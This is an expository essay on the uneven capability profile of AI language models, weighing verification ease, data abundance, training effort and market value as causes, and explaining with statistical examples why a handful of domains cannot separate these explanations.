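# Why the causes of uneven AI capability are hard to identify from a few domains

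## The uneven profile, its rival explanations and what it means to identify a cause

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from enormous amounts of text and then from practice on chosen tasks. Their abilities are very uneven. Systems from Google and OpenAI correctly answered five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. This pattern is usually called "jagged intelligence". The Indian Express, which recounts both episodes, credits the term to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who used it in 2024.

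Researchers mostly describe the pattern by domain, meaning a family of related tasks that they compare as one unit, such as programming, mathematics or legal drafting. AI is most capable in mathematics and programming, and several things could explain this. Answers are easy to check, the internet has a lot of relevant text, developers put more work into these domains, and customers pay well for the results.

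Which of these explanations is right matters most for predicting which domain will improve next. If easy checking is the main cause, a good automatic checker for legal drafting would bring rapid progress there. If the main cause is money and staff time, the checker alone would do little, and progress would depend on a developer spending heavily on legal drafting.

### Strong and weak results in late 2026

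The most striking successes are in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI released a proof on 8 September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted a proof from an unreleased model on 10 November that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is free of contradictions and exceptions. That is half of another Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", remains open.

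Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers thin out along the number line. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and found every step valid.

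Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. When Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming this for the Riemann proof, although James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a group under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found different arguments in the Navier–Stokes Lean code and the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, so his proof is evidence of what a person and a model can do together.

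AI models are also strong at programming, but less evenly. Anthropic reported on 9 November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, against 62.3% for the company's earlier Opus 5.5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the figure but warns that vendors' own numbers are claims, not independent tests. Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities reported weaker results the same month. They collected 37,463 requests from real coding sessions, picked out cases where users had visibly struggled with their AI tools, and kept 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria. Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met about 70% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 26.4% of the tasks. It completed 41% of small edits whose instructions came from images, recordings or documents, and 17.9%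 of edits that ran across a whole code repository. The scores are bound to be low because the researchers chose tasks where users had already struggled with AI tools. Still, the gap between the two kinds of edit lies within a single domain, and an average score for programming hides it.

Performance is much weaker on work judged by whether a client would accept it. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay on Upwork. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), the median project took 11.5 hours of human work and cost $200, and the deliverables include video, audio, 3D models and engineering drawings. People grade every submission because current automated systems cannot, and a project counts as automated when the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent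 automated 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, which was still the highest on the leaderboard on 7 September 2026 (Yanakiev, *Can AI agents replace freelancers*, 2026).

A sixfold rise in under a year is fast, so this work lags more in its current level than in its rate of improvement. The comparison with mathematics is also lopsided, because a proof of a famous conjecture is a best case, while the 15.8% is an average over all projects. A model may go through thousands of flawed arguments, and people hear about the one that passed the check. A model may also fail on a video project because it handles video badly, regardless of how hard it is to define a good video.

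### How a model learns, step by step

Every explanation of the uneven profile refers to one of two stages of training, so it helps to have both in view.

In pretraining, a developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The model learns to imitate what people have written, and it learns most about the subjects they have written about most.

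Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes afterwards. Toner describes the loop in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. The model receives a problem and writes out a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. An automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a comparison with a known answer, passes or fails the answer. The training algorithm then makes similar chains of reasoning more likely after a pass and less likely after a fail, and the loop repeats. A training environment is a task set-up with a checker, in which the model can make these repeated attempts.

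Let r be 1 when an attempt passes and 0 when it fails, and let b be the model's current pass rate on the task. In the simplest algorithms, each attempt shifts the model in proportion to r − b. If it always fails or always passes, r equals b and the model learns nothing from the attempt. The average squared size of the shift is proportional to b(1 − b), which peaks when the model passes half the time.

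Pretraining has to lift the pass rate above zero before practice can have any effect, so the two stages depend on each other. Training at a low pass rate is also feasible only where checking takes little time or money. Suppose a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A computer can run a thousand software tests in very little time, but a lawyer who spends an hour checking each draft contract would need a thousand hours to find one success. Toner similarly argues that the main limit on training is computing power when grading is automatic, and the number of attempts a developer can pay people to read when humans do the grading.

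A checker also helps after training has ended. A user or developer can let the model try many times and keep the attempt that passes. OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with 1,024 attempts at each problem and a selection method that the company did not disclose. In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, set a coding agent to speed up a piece of Shopify's software that hundreds of people had improved over twenty years. The agent ran around 120 experiments against 974 existing tests and a speed benchmark, and the software then processed templates 53% faster. The agent used the tests to sort good changes from bad, without any retraining of the model.

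### The rival explanations

The best-known explanation is verification ease: how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can check a proposed answer. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave it the form of a law in 2025. The ease of training AI on a task, he wrote, is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties:

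- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei's examples show that tasks vary widely in how easy they are to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A claim that some new diet is healthy takes a moment to make and years to test. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check. A competition problem becomes trivial to check once someone has written an answer key, and a programming problem becomes quick to check once someone has written good tests. Ease of verification therefore depends on earlier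 work as well as the task itself, which complicates treating it as a fixed trait of a domain.

Karpathy put forward a similar view in *Verifiability* (November 2025), writing that older software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what people can verify. A model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). Where these conditions fail, ability has to come from imitation or from what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization". He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

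Both versions differ from the looser idea that AI does well wherever questions have right answers. Toner shows the difference with two examples. Whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but only a laboratory experiment can reveal it. It is easy to check whether a poem satisfies a list of constraints, even though there is no single right poem. If the verification account is correct, it should be far easier to train AI to write the poem than to predict the reaction.

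Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it means benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks on which AI might have done just as well.

Another possible explanation is data abundance, the amount of relevant text or other material that a domain supplies for pretraining. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that progress concentrates where training data and evaluation metrics are rich and stalls where they are thin. People leave plenty of text behind, but they rarely write down how they noticed a mistake or changed their minds, so models see little of those processes. As one symptom, the paper describes a test in which leading models of late 2025 were asked to build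 a small web application for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of valid lines of code for the board but most often filled it with illegal positions. The paper's thesis combines two causes, data and metrics, and a domain that has one often has the other.

A case within programming comes closer to separating the effect of training data from the effect of being able to check the output. In October 2025 Karpathy said that coding agents were very good at code that occurs often on the internet but unhelpful on nanochat, his own small language-model project, because he had structured it in an unusual way. Both kinds of code can be checked by running them, but the models had seen fewer examples similar to nanochat. This is one programmer's experience. It also describes models that no longer lead, since he wrote in February 2026 that coding agents had basically started to work in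 December 2025.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that uneven coverage can produce jaggedness without a checker. He imagines tasks along a line, with randomly scattered points where the model has the right answer, on average λ per unit of length. The model interpolates between neighbouring points. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X, which is zero at the ends of the gap, X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average. The average gap on the line has length 1/λ, but the average gap a user encounters has length 2/λ, because a task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ). Tripling the coverage cuts this error to a third but leaves the relative unevenness unchanged.

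Gans uses one λ for the whole line, so the gaps in his model arise by chance. To explain why AI does better at mathematics than at consulting, the model would need a separate λ for each domain. Gans also lets λ stand for anything that makes an AI model reliable in some neighbourhood of tasks, so either text or practice with a checker could raise it.

Another possible cause is training effort, meaning the compute, training environments, expert labour and staff attention that a developer spends on a domain. Toner's first explanation for why reasoning models are good at mathematics and code is that developers trained them on a lot of both. She ranks automatic grading first among the reasons for that choice, which also include the prestige of hard problems, the money in coding and the companies' own expertise in it. Karpathy himself moved some way towards this view in 2026. Dubach, in *Karpathy's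 Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that users depend on what the labs choose to train on, and that they "fly" on tasks that reinforcement learning covered and struggle on tasks outside the training data. A summary of the same interview on the site xskill contains a rough formula that multiplies verifiability by training attention, among other factors.

Differences between developers give some support to the effort account. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall across eleven high-value domains but describes it as bad at software engineering. Every developer can check code equally easily and has access to much the same public code. If one company's best model is relatively weak at coding, something specific to that company must be part of the reason, and training effort is the obvious candidate. This inference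 depends on the benchmark's reliability, and the benchmark has only 206 tasks across the eleven domains.

Economic value is often listed as another rival explanation. In an April 2026 post, Karpathy gave it as one of two reasons for the progress in coding, since developers assign the largest share of their staff to the most valuable business uses. But a high price for legal advice can change a model only through something else, such as the spending it attracts or the data that people produce because the work pays. Economic value is therefore better treated as an explanation of training effort than as an alternative to it.

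Some people emphasize how often feedback arrives. A reader who commented on Toner's essay argued that the important factor is how finely a trainer can score partial progress. A program that passes seven of ten tests gets a partial score, while a mathematical proof is rewarded only at the end. Wei's idea of continuous reward is similar, and he thinks speed of iteration explains why progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one. Mineault and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding correct intermediate steps improves mathematical reasoning, but add that for most tasks nobody knows what the correct steps are.

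Taken literally, the reader's comment implies that AI should be much better at programming than at mathematics, but the proofs of autumn 2026 don't fit that. Lean may explain part of the discrepancy, because it accepts or rejects each step of a proof separately, though it doesn't show whether a valid step brings the proof closer to the theorem.

### Identification and sampling error

Each of these accounts fits the profile of late 2026. Whether more measurement could distinguish between them depends on which of two kinds of ignorance is involved.

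Sampling error is the uncertainty from seeing only some of the cases. The Remote Labor Index score of 15.8% is based on 230 of the benchmark's 240 projects (the other ten are public examples). If those 230 are independent draws from a larger pool of similar work, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. With a hundred times as many projects, it would fall to about 0.24. Enough additional data of the same sort will always make the estimate more precise.

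Identification concerns what would remain unknown even with unlimited data. The econometrician Charles Manski, who set out the distinction in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1995), asks what a researcher could conclude from an unlimited amount of a given kind of data. A causal account is identified if that data would single it out. If two accounts predict exactly the same data, no amount of it can distinguish them.

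Two people can explain the same scores differently. One believes that mathematics and programming lead because models can practise there against automatic checks. The other believes that they lead because developers spent the most on them, and that legal drafting would have led if it had received the same compute and expert labour, with lawyers as graders. On the second view, the automatic checks are a by-product of the spending, since a company that spends heavily on a domain will also build tools to grade it. Both people expect high scores in mathematics and programming and low scores in consulting, so another million test questions in each domain would make the scores more precise but would not settle the disagreement.

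To make progress, they need a different kind of data or an assumption they both accept. They could look for a domain that is easy to check but that developers have neglected (Toner suspects constrained poetry is one), or for one that is hard to check but has received a lot of money. Identification can also be partial. Data may rule out both that checking explains nothing and that it explains everything, and still leave a wide range in between.

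### The causal question and a diagram

Ease of verification is plainly associated with AI capability. The causal question is how much capability would rise if a domain became easier to check and nothing else changed. Suppose every developer were given a free program that graded contracts as reliably as a good test suite grades code. The effect of easier verification is the difference between how well models would then draft contracts and how well they would have drafted them without the program.

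Let C be capability and V be verification ease. In Judea Pearl's notation, the causal effect of V on C is E[C | do(V = high)] − E[C | do(V = low)], where "do" means that someone sets V from outside. Comparing existing domains gives E[C | V = high] − E[C | V = low]. The two are equal only if easy-to-check domains do not also differ in other ways that affect capability.

The phrase "nothing else changed" is ambiguous, because developers given a free contract checker would probably move compute and staff towards contracts. Someone forecasting the future of legal work would want to include that response, and so would measure the checker's total effect. Someone asking whether practice against a checker is in itself a better way to learn would hold spending fixed and measure the direct effect. The direct effect may also depend on the level at which spending is fixed, because a checker that no developer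 uses in training can help only when the model is used, by sorting its attempts.

The claims so far can be drawn as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Its five elements are ease of verification (including how often feedback comes), data abundance, market value, training effort and capability.

| Arrow | How the influence works |
|---|---|
| Verification ease → capability | Cheap checks allow more attempts in training, and let users pick out the good attempts afterwards |
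| Data abundance → capability | Pretraining covers the domain more densely and lifts the first pass rate above zero |
| Training effort → capability | Developers buy compute, training environments and expert labour for the domain |
| Market value → training effort | Developers spend where customers pay |
| Verification ease → training effort | Developers spend where extra compute reliably brings gains |
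| Training effort → verification ease | Developers write answer keys, tests and graders |
| Training effort → data abundance | Developers buy or commission material |
| Market value → verification ease and data abundance | Firms test and document valuable work, whether or not AI is involved |
| Capability → training effort and market value | Early success attracts more spending and more customers |

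Training effort is a mediator in this diagram, a factor through which a cause produces its effect, because easy checking attracts spending on training and the spending raises capability. An analyst who compares only domains with equal spending therefore leaves out part of the effect of easy checking. Market value is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. It gives firms a reason to write software tests and AI developers a reason to train on software, so tests and capability would be correlated even if the tests contributed nothing. An analyst who ignores market value will attribute some of its effect to the tests.

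Several arrows run in both directions, which makes sense only if they act over time. Spending in one year produces the checkers available the next, and a model's success this year affects next year's budget. A table of scores from a single month shows the combined result but not which factor came first.

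## Too few independent domains

A table of AI scores by domain may summarise thousands of tasks but cover only a few domains, which limits what it can show about why the domains differ. If legal drafting lags because contracts are slow to check, scores on a thousand more contracts would not help to show this, because those contracts would be just as slow to check. Only scores from other domains, some easier to check and some harder, could help to show whether that is the reason.

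Education researchers meet the same problem in schools. If one school adopts a new mathematics course and another does not, testing 500 pupils in each gives 1,000 results but only one comparison, and the higher-scoring school may simply have better teachers. In 1984 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert gave the name pseudoreplication to the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, applies his point to AI evaluation. It also cites a rule from econometrics that analysts should count groups at the level where the suspected cause varies. An analyst therefore counts schools if whole schools adopt the course, and domains if ease of checking varies by domain.

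### A thousand tasks worth sixteen

The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard formula for this loss in 1965. Suppose a sample consists of groups with m observations each. Let ρ be the share of the total variation that lies between groups instead of within them. Grouping then multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that the sample is worth.

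If ρ is 0.3 (an invented but not extreme value), a benchmark with 1,000 tasks, 200 in each of five domains, has a design effect of 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7. Its 1,000 tasks are therefore equivalent to about 16.5 independent ones. Ten times as many tasks in the same five domains would raise that figure only to 16.65, and no number of tasks could raise it above 16.7.

The ceiling exists because adding tasks to each domain reduces only part of the variance of the average. With k domains of m tasks each and a total variance of σ² per task, the variance of the average is σ²[ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)]. As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change, so the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, here 5/0.3, or about 17. Using more domains raises this limit. The same 1,000 tasks spread over 50 domains would have an effective sample size of about 149.

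De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules that engineers had written for equipment such as chillers and boilers. Many questions share a rule, and a model that can apply the rule tends to get most of them right. *DiagnosticIQ* therefore estimates an effective sample size of only about 130, or one independent observation for every fifty questions. The three best models scored within a point of each other, and tests that accounted for the grouping could not distinguish them.

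Even 16.5 is a generous figure for the five-domain example, because it assumes that the analyst already knows ρ. In practice she has to estimate the variation between domains from only five. If she fits a straight line through the five domain averages to see whether scores rise with ease of checking, she has three degrees of freedom left, and a 95% confidence interval has to extend 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. Clustered standard errors, the common software fix, are unreliable with so few clusters. *GYROval* gives a rule of thumb of about 50, and nobody has a list of 50 clearly distinct domains with comparable scores.

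### The best result that six domains can give

A permutation test shows the limit without any assumptions about variances. Suppose six domains, three easy to check and three hard, are ranked by AI performance, and the easy ones take the top three places, as the verification account predicts. If ease of checking had nothing to do with performance, any three of the six would be equally likely to take those places. There are 20 ways to choose three domains from six, so the easy ones would take the top three places by chance with probability 1/20, or 0.05.

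Many fields treat 0.05 as the threshold for taking a result seriously, and here it is the lowest probability the data could give. If a hard domain takes third place and pushes an easy one into fourth, the probability doubles to 2/20. An analyst who had not chosen the direction of the effect in advance would have to double both figures.

Eight domains, split evenly into easy and hard, give a stronger test. There are 70 ways to choose four domains from eight, so the probability of a perfect ranking by chance is 1/70, or about 0.014. If the fourth and fifth domains swap places, the probability of a ranking at least that good is 2/70, which is still below 0.05. If one easy domain drops from fourth place to sixth, the probability rises to 4/70, or about 0.057.

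These numbers are also too favourable, because people proposed the verification account after noticing that AI was good at mathematics and programming. Using those two domains to test the account counts the same observation twice. Without them, four of the six domains remain, only one of which is easy to check, and even a perfect ranking would occur by chance with probability 1/4.

The test also can't rule out explanations other than chance. Any other trait that divides the six domains the same way, such as a large market, gives the same 1/20 result, and there are more plausible traits than domains.

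### Domains that share models and training

The permutation test treats every domain as an independent draw, but developers train one model and test it in all of them. Someone could reply that thirty models in six domains give 180 scores, and that if nearly all thirty do better at mathematics than at consulting, the pattern is very unlikely to be chance.

The profile that current models share is certainly not due to chance, but the thirty models were all tested on the same six domains. The models are also not independent of each other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train models on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise them against the same known benchmarks. If something all developers do causes the uneven profile, every model will have that profile.

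The domains are also linked because training in one can improve performance in another. Several recent experiments have measured this effect, called transfer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with little training beyond pretraining, and gave it reinforcement learning on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, using a simple program to check each final answer. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming. On Arena-Hard, where another AI model judges open-ended answers against those of an older GPT-4, its win rate rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from the model learning to give a complete answer at all.

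Transfer varies a lot between models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two larger models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 29.4% to 35.3% for the Qwen model but barely changed for Google's Gemma (30.5% to 30.8%). On a software tool use test, Qwen lost eight points and Gemma gained nine. An analyst therefore can't correct for the overlap by plugging a single correlation between mathematics and programming into a formula.

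Gains from training also tend to transfer to some domains but not others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained only on code improved by about 9 points on code and 15 on mathematics. Models trained on mathematics, code or both did not improve on average on questions about law, finance and medicine.

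All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and opinions differ on how much transfer happens in frontier models. Beren Millidge, who runs the technical side of the AI developer Zyphra, said in September 2026 that researchers already see reinforcement learning generalise in practice, according to the transcript in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, bets that gains in mathematics and coding will do little to help AI learn most other jobs.

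If Hu and colleagues' pattern holds for frontier models, mathematics and programming are closer to one observation than two. Merging them in the six-domain example leaves five units, two of them easy to check, so a perfect ranking would occur by chance with probability 1/10.

Transfer can also distort estimates of the effect's size. If practice against checkers in mathematics makes a model better at open-ended conversation, then some of the benefit of checkers shows up in a domain that has no checkers. The gap between domains with and without checkers would then understate how much checkers matter.

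Anthropologists have argued about this problem since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent customs in about 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute. He found that certain customs tended to occur together and took this as evidence that one led to the other. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the societies were independent, since neighbours copy customs and related peoples inherit them from common ancestors. Researchers call this Galton's problem. In AI, transfer between domains resembles copying, and shared pretraining resembles common ancestry. Anthropologists usually respond by choosing societies that are far apart in geography and language. Unlike anthropologists, AI researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model in one domain and testing it in another.

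### How many dimensions benchmark scores contain

Several researchers have asked how many separate abilities AI benchmarks measure. They mostly use principal component analysis or similar methods, which find the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. If one sum accounts for nearly all of the variation, the benchmarks rank models in much the same order, and a model's score on one benchmark is a good predictor of its scores on the rest.

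The best-known single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of the underlying data captures about half the variance and weights every benchmark positively and by a similar amount. A second component is borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at long tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and hard mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models are all Claude models. The remaining components look like noise.

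Other studies find an even stronger first component. Krakauer examined 19 models on five benchmarks and found that this component explained 90% of the variance. He measures the effective number of dimensions as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance that one component explains. His figures give about 1.2 dimensions for the five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance. However, the *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study found three factors and another found one.

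The choice of models explains part of the difference. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was almost as high between categories such as mathematics and coding (0.68) as within them (0.79). Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates inflates such figures, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on any test. Krakauer's results are consistent with this. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The later group has only four models, so the drop is only suggestive.

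The method behind these results subtracts each benchmark's average score before looking for components. This removes differences in level between domains such as mathematics and consulting, leaving only the differences between models. The results therefore cannot show that AI is equally good at everything, and the high correlations do not explain its uneven profile. The correlations do confirm that extra models add little information, because a new model mostly scores higher or lower on all benchmarks together.

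Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only work on raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmark scores look roughly the same in either world, though it regards the second component, which is associated with Claude models, as slight evidence for the contingent one. In both worlds, scores in different domains rise together, so an analyst who tracks five domains over time does not get five independent histories.

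### Where one domain ends and the next begins

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a domain, and their divisions, though all reasonable, give different sample sizes. Hu and colleagues used three domains: mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive reasoning, which included law, finance and medicine. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four, with logic and puzzles as separate domains alongside mathematics and science. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used six and put puzzles under logic.

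The choice of how to divide domains matters most when someone makes it after seeing the scores. Suppose an analyst has four domains, with mathematics and programming scoring above law and consulting. If the order were random, mathematics and programming would take the top two places with probability 1/6. She then splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and programming into writing new code and fixing old code. All four parts score above law and consulting, and the probability falls to 1/15. If she also splits law and consulting in two, and their parts all stay at the bottom, it falls to 1/70. Her evidence now looks about twelve times stronger, although she has no new information.

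Researchers can also redraw domain boundaries to protect an explanation. In the coding study described earlier, GPT-6 Astra did far better on small edits than on edits across a whole repository. Someone who wants programming to count as a success can define the domain around the small edits and classify the rest as "project management". Listing the domains and tasks before looking at any results prevents this.

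Putting two kinds of task in the same domain when training on one improves the other does not always give clear boundaries, because transfer can be much stronger in one direction. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training a small model on logic problems raised its mathematics score by 24 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics itself (26 points), which suggests that the two belong together. But training on mathematics raised its logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 for training on logic, which suggests that they are separate domains.

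The strongest objection to this argument is that domains are the wrong unit. Jason Wei's five properties describe tasks, and tasks within a domain differ in how easy they are to check. A programmer can test a sorting function in a second, but nobody can quickly test whether a codebase will be easy to maintain in five years. If analysts score each task for ease of checking, they can compare tasks within programming and get hundreds of observations instead of one.

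This reply is partly right, because comparisons within a domain are informative when the suspected cause varies from task to task. They also hold fixed whatever the whole domain shares, such as its market. But the tasks still come in families, as the maintenance questions did, so the number of independent observations would be closer to the number of families than to the number of tasks. Cheng, Hao and their co-authors found that many mathematics datasets reuse the same old competition problems, and removing every question whose full text appeared inside another eliminated 27.2% of their mathematics samples. A domain's total share of a developer's budget and the size of its market each take one value for the whole domain, so dividing it into more tasks adds no observations on those causes.

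The political scientist Arend Lijphart described the same problem in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method* (1971), summarizing it as "many variables, small number of cases". There are few countries, and they differ in many ways. His first recommendation was to find more cases, and another was to compare regions within a single country, which share much of their history and law. Regional comparisons work well for studying a cause that differs between regions, such as local wealth, but they cannot reveal the effect of a constitution that all the regions share.

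## Explanations that rise and fall together

Having few cases does the most damage when the possible causes also move together, and the explanations for uneven AI capability do. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, published a rough formula that combines four of them:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The summary covers an interview Karpathy gave at an event run by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm. An AI model wrote the summary from the transcript and his earlier posts, and he vouched only that it "reads ok without glaring mistakes". In the interview he put the idea more loosely, as a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". In a post on X about the same event, Karpathy (2026) added that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with his explanation. The formula is therefore tentative, but it is definite enough to show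 what we can and cannot conclude from domain scores.

### Four coefficients

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With an unknown coefficient in front of each factor, the formula becomes

log C = β₀ + β₁ log V + β₂ log T + β₃ log D + β₄ log E + error,

where C is capability, V is verification ease, T is training effort, D is data abundance and E is economic value. Each coefficient is the percentage change in capability that goes with a 1% change in one factor while the other three stay the same. Karpathy's formula is the special case in which all four coefficients equal 1. If verification ease explained everything, β₁ would be positive and the other three would be zero. The rival explanations have become rival sets of coefficients. Whether the factors really multiply is a separate question that needs an experiment.

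If economic value raises capability only by attracting training effort, its coefficient, β₄, should be zero once T is in the equation. But developers do not publish what they spend on each domain, so an outside analyst would probably have to use economic value as a stand-in for training effort, and could not then estimate both coefficients.

Programming is near the top on all four factors, for connected reasons. Software failures cost companies money, so programmers write automated tests. Many publish the code and tests together, so a single public repository supplies both pretraining text and raw material for a training environment. Companies also pay well for help with code, which gives AI developers a reason to devote compute and staff time to it. A domain that is high on all four factors, or low on all four, fits almost any set of positive coefficients.

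### What overlap does to the estimates

Collinearity is the condition in which explanatory factors vary together so closely that nobody can estimate their separate effects well. Statisticians measure the damage with the variance inflation factor. For each factor, the analyst works out R², the share of its variation between domains that the other factors account for. The variance of that factor's estimated coefficient is then

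1/(1 − R²)

times what it would have been if the factor were unrelated to the others.

Suppose verification ease and data abundance are the only two factors in the model and have a correlation of 0.95. R² is 0.95², or 0.9025, so the variance inflation factor is 1/0.0975, or about 10.3. The standard error of each factor's estimated effect is therefore about 3.2 times as large as it would be if the factors were uncorrelated. Recovering the lost precision takes about ten times as many domains, so an analyst who would have needed 20 domains without the overlap needs about 200.

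Adding more correlated factors makes their effects harder to separate. Two factors with a correlation of 0.9 each have a variance inflation factor of 5.3. With four factors, all correlated with one another at 0.9, it rises to 7.6.

Collinearity makes it hard to separate the effects of two factors, but an analyst can still estimate their combined effect. If the factors are on the same standardised scale with a correlation of 0.95, she can estimate the sum of their coefficients about six times as precisely as the difference between them. The sum is enough to predict how AI will do in a new domain where easy checking and plentiful text occur together, as they did in the old ones. To predict what happens when only one factor changes, she needs the separate coefficients. For example, a new automatic checker for contracts would make them easier to check without adding any legal text.

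### One domain that decides everything

More data can still help when the two factors have a correlation of 0.95, but if they match exactly, more data of the same kind is useless and the problem becomes one of identification. The table below contains invented numbers for six domains. The ratings run from 1 to 5 and stand for logarithms, so that a straight-line model applies.

| Domain (all numbers invented) | Verification ease | Data abundance | Capability score |
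|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 4 | 74 |
| Tax accounting | 3 | 3 | 58 |
| Legal drafting | 2 | 2 | 42 |
| Event planning | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Essay writing | 1 | 5 | 58 |

In every domain except essay writing, the two ratings are equal, and each extra point on both goes with 16 extra points of capability. The effects of one point of verification ease and one point of data abundance must therefore add up to 16. Essay writing has the same verification rating as event planning, but its data rating is four points higher and its score is 32 points higher. Each point of data abundance is therefore worth 8, which leaves 8 for verification ease.

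The split depends entirely on the essay-writing score. If it were 42 instead of 58, a point of data abundance would be worth 4 and a point of verification ease 12. If it were 74, those values would be reversed. No other domain bears on the split, so the fitted model matches the essay-writing score exactly, whatever that score is. The analyst therefore cannot detect a mistake in the score from the model's errors. Essays are also hard to check, so this is probably the least reliable score in the table.

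The variance inflation factor does not detect this. It is only 1.33 for the six domains because essay writing is an outlier that lowers the correlation between the two ratings to 0.5.

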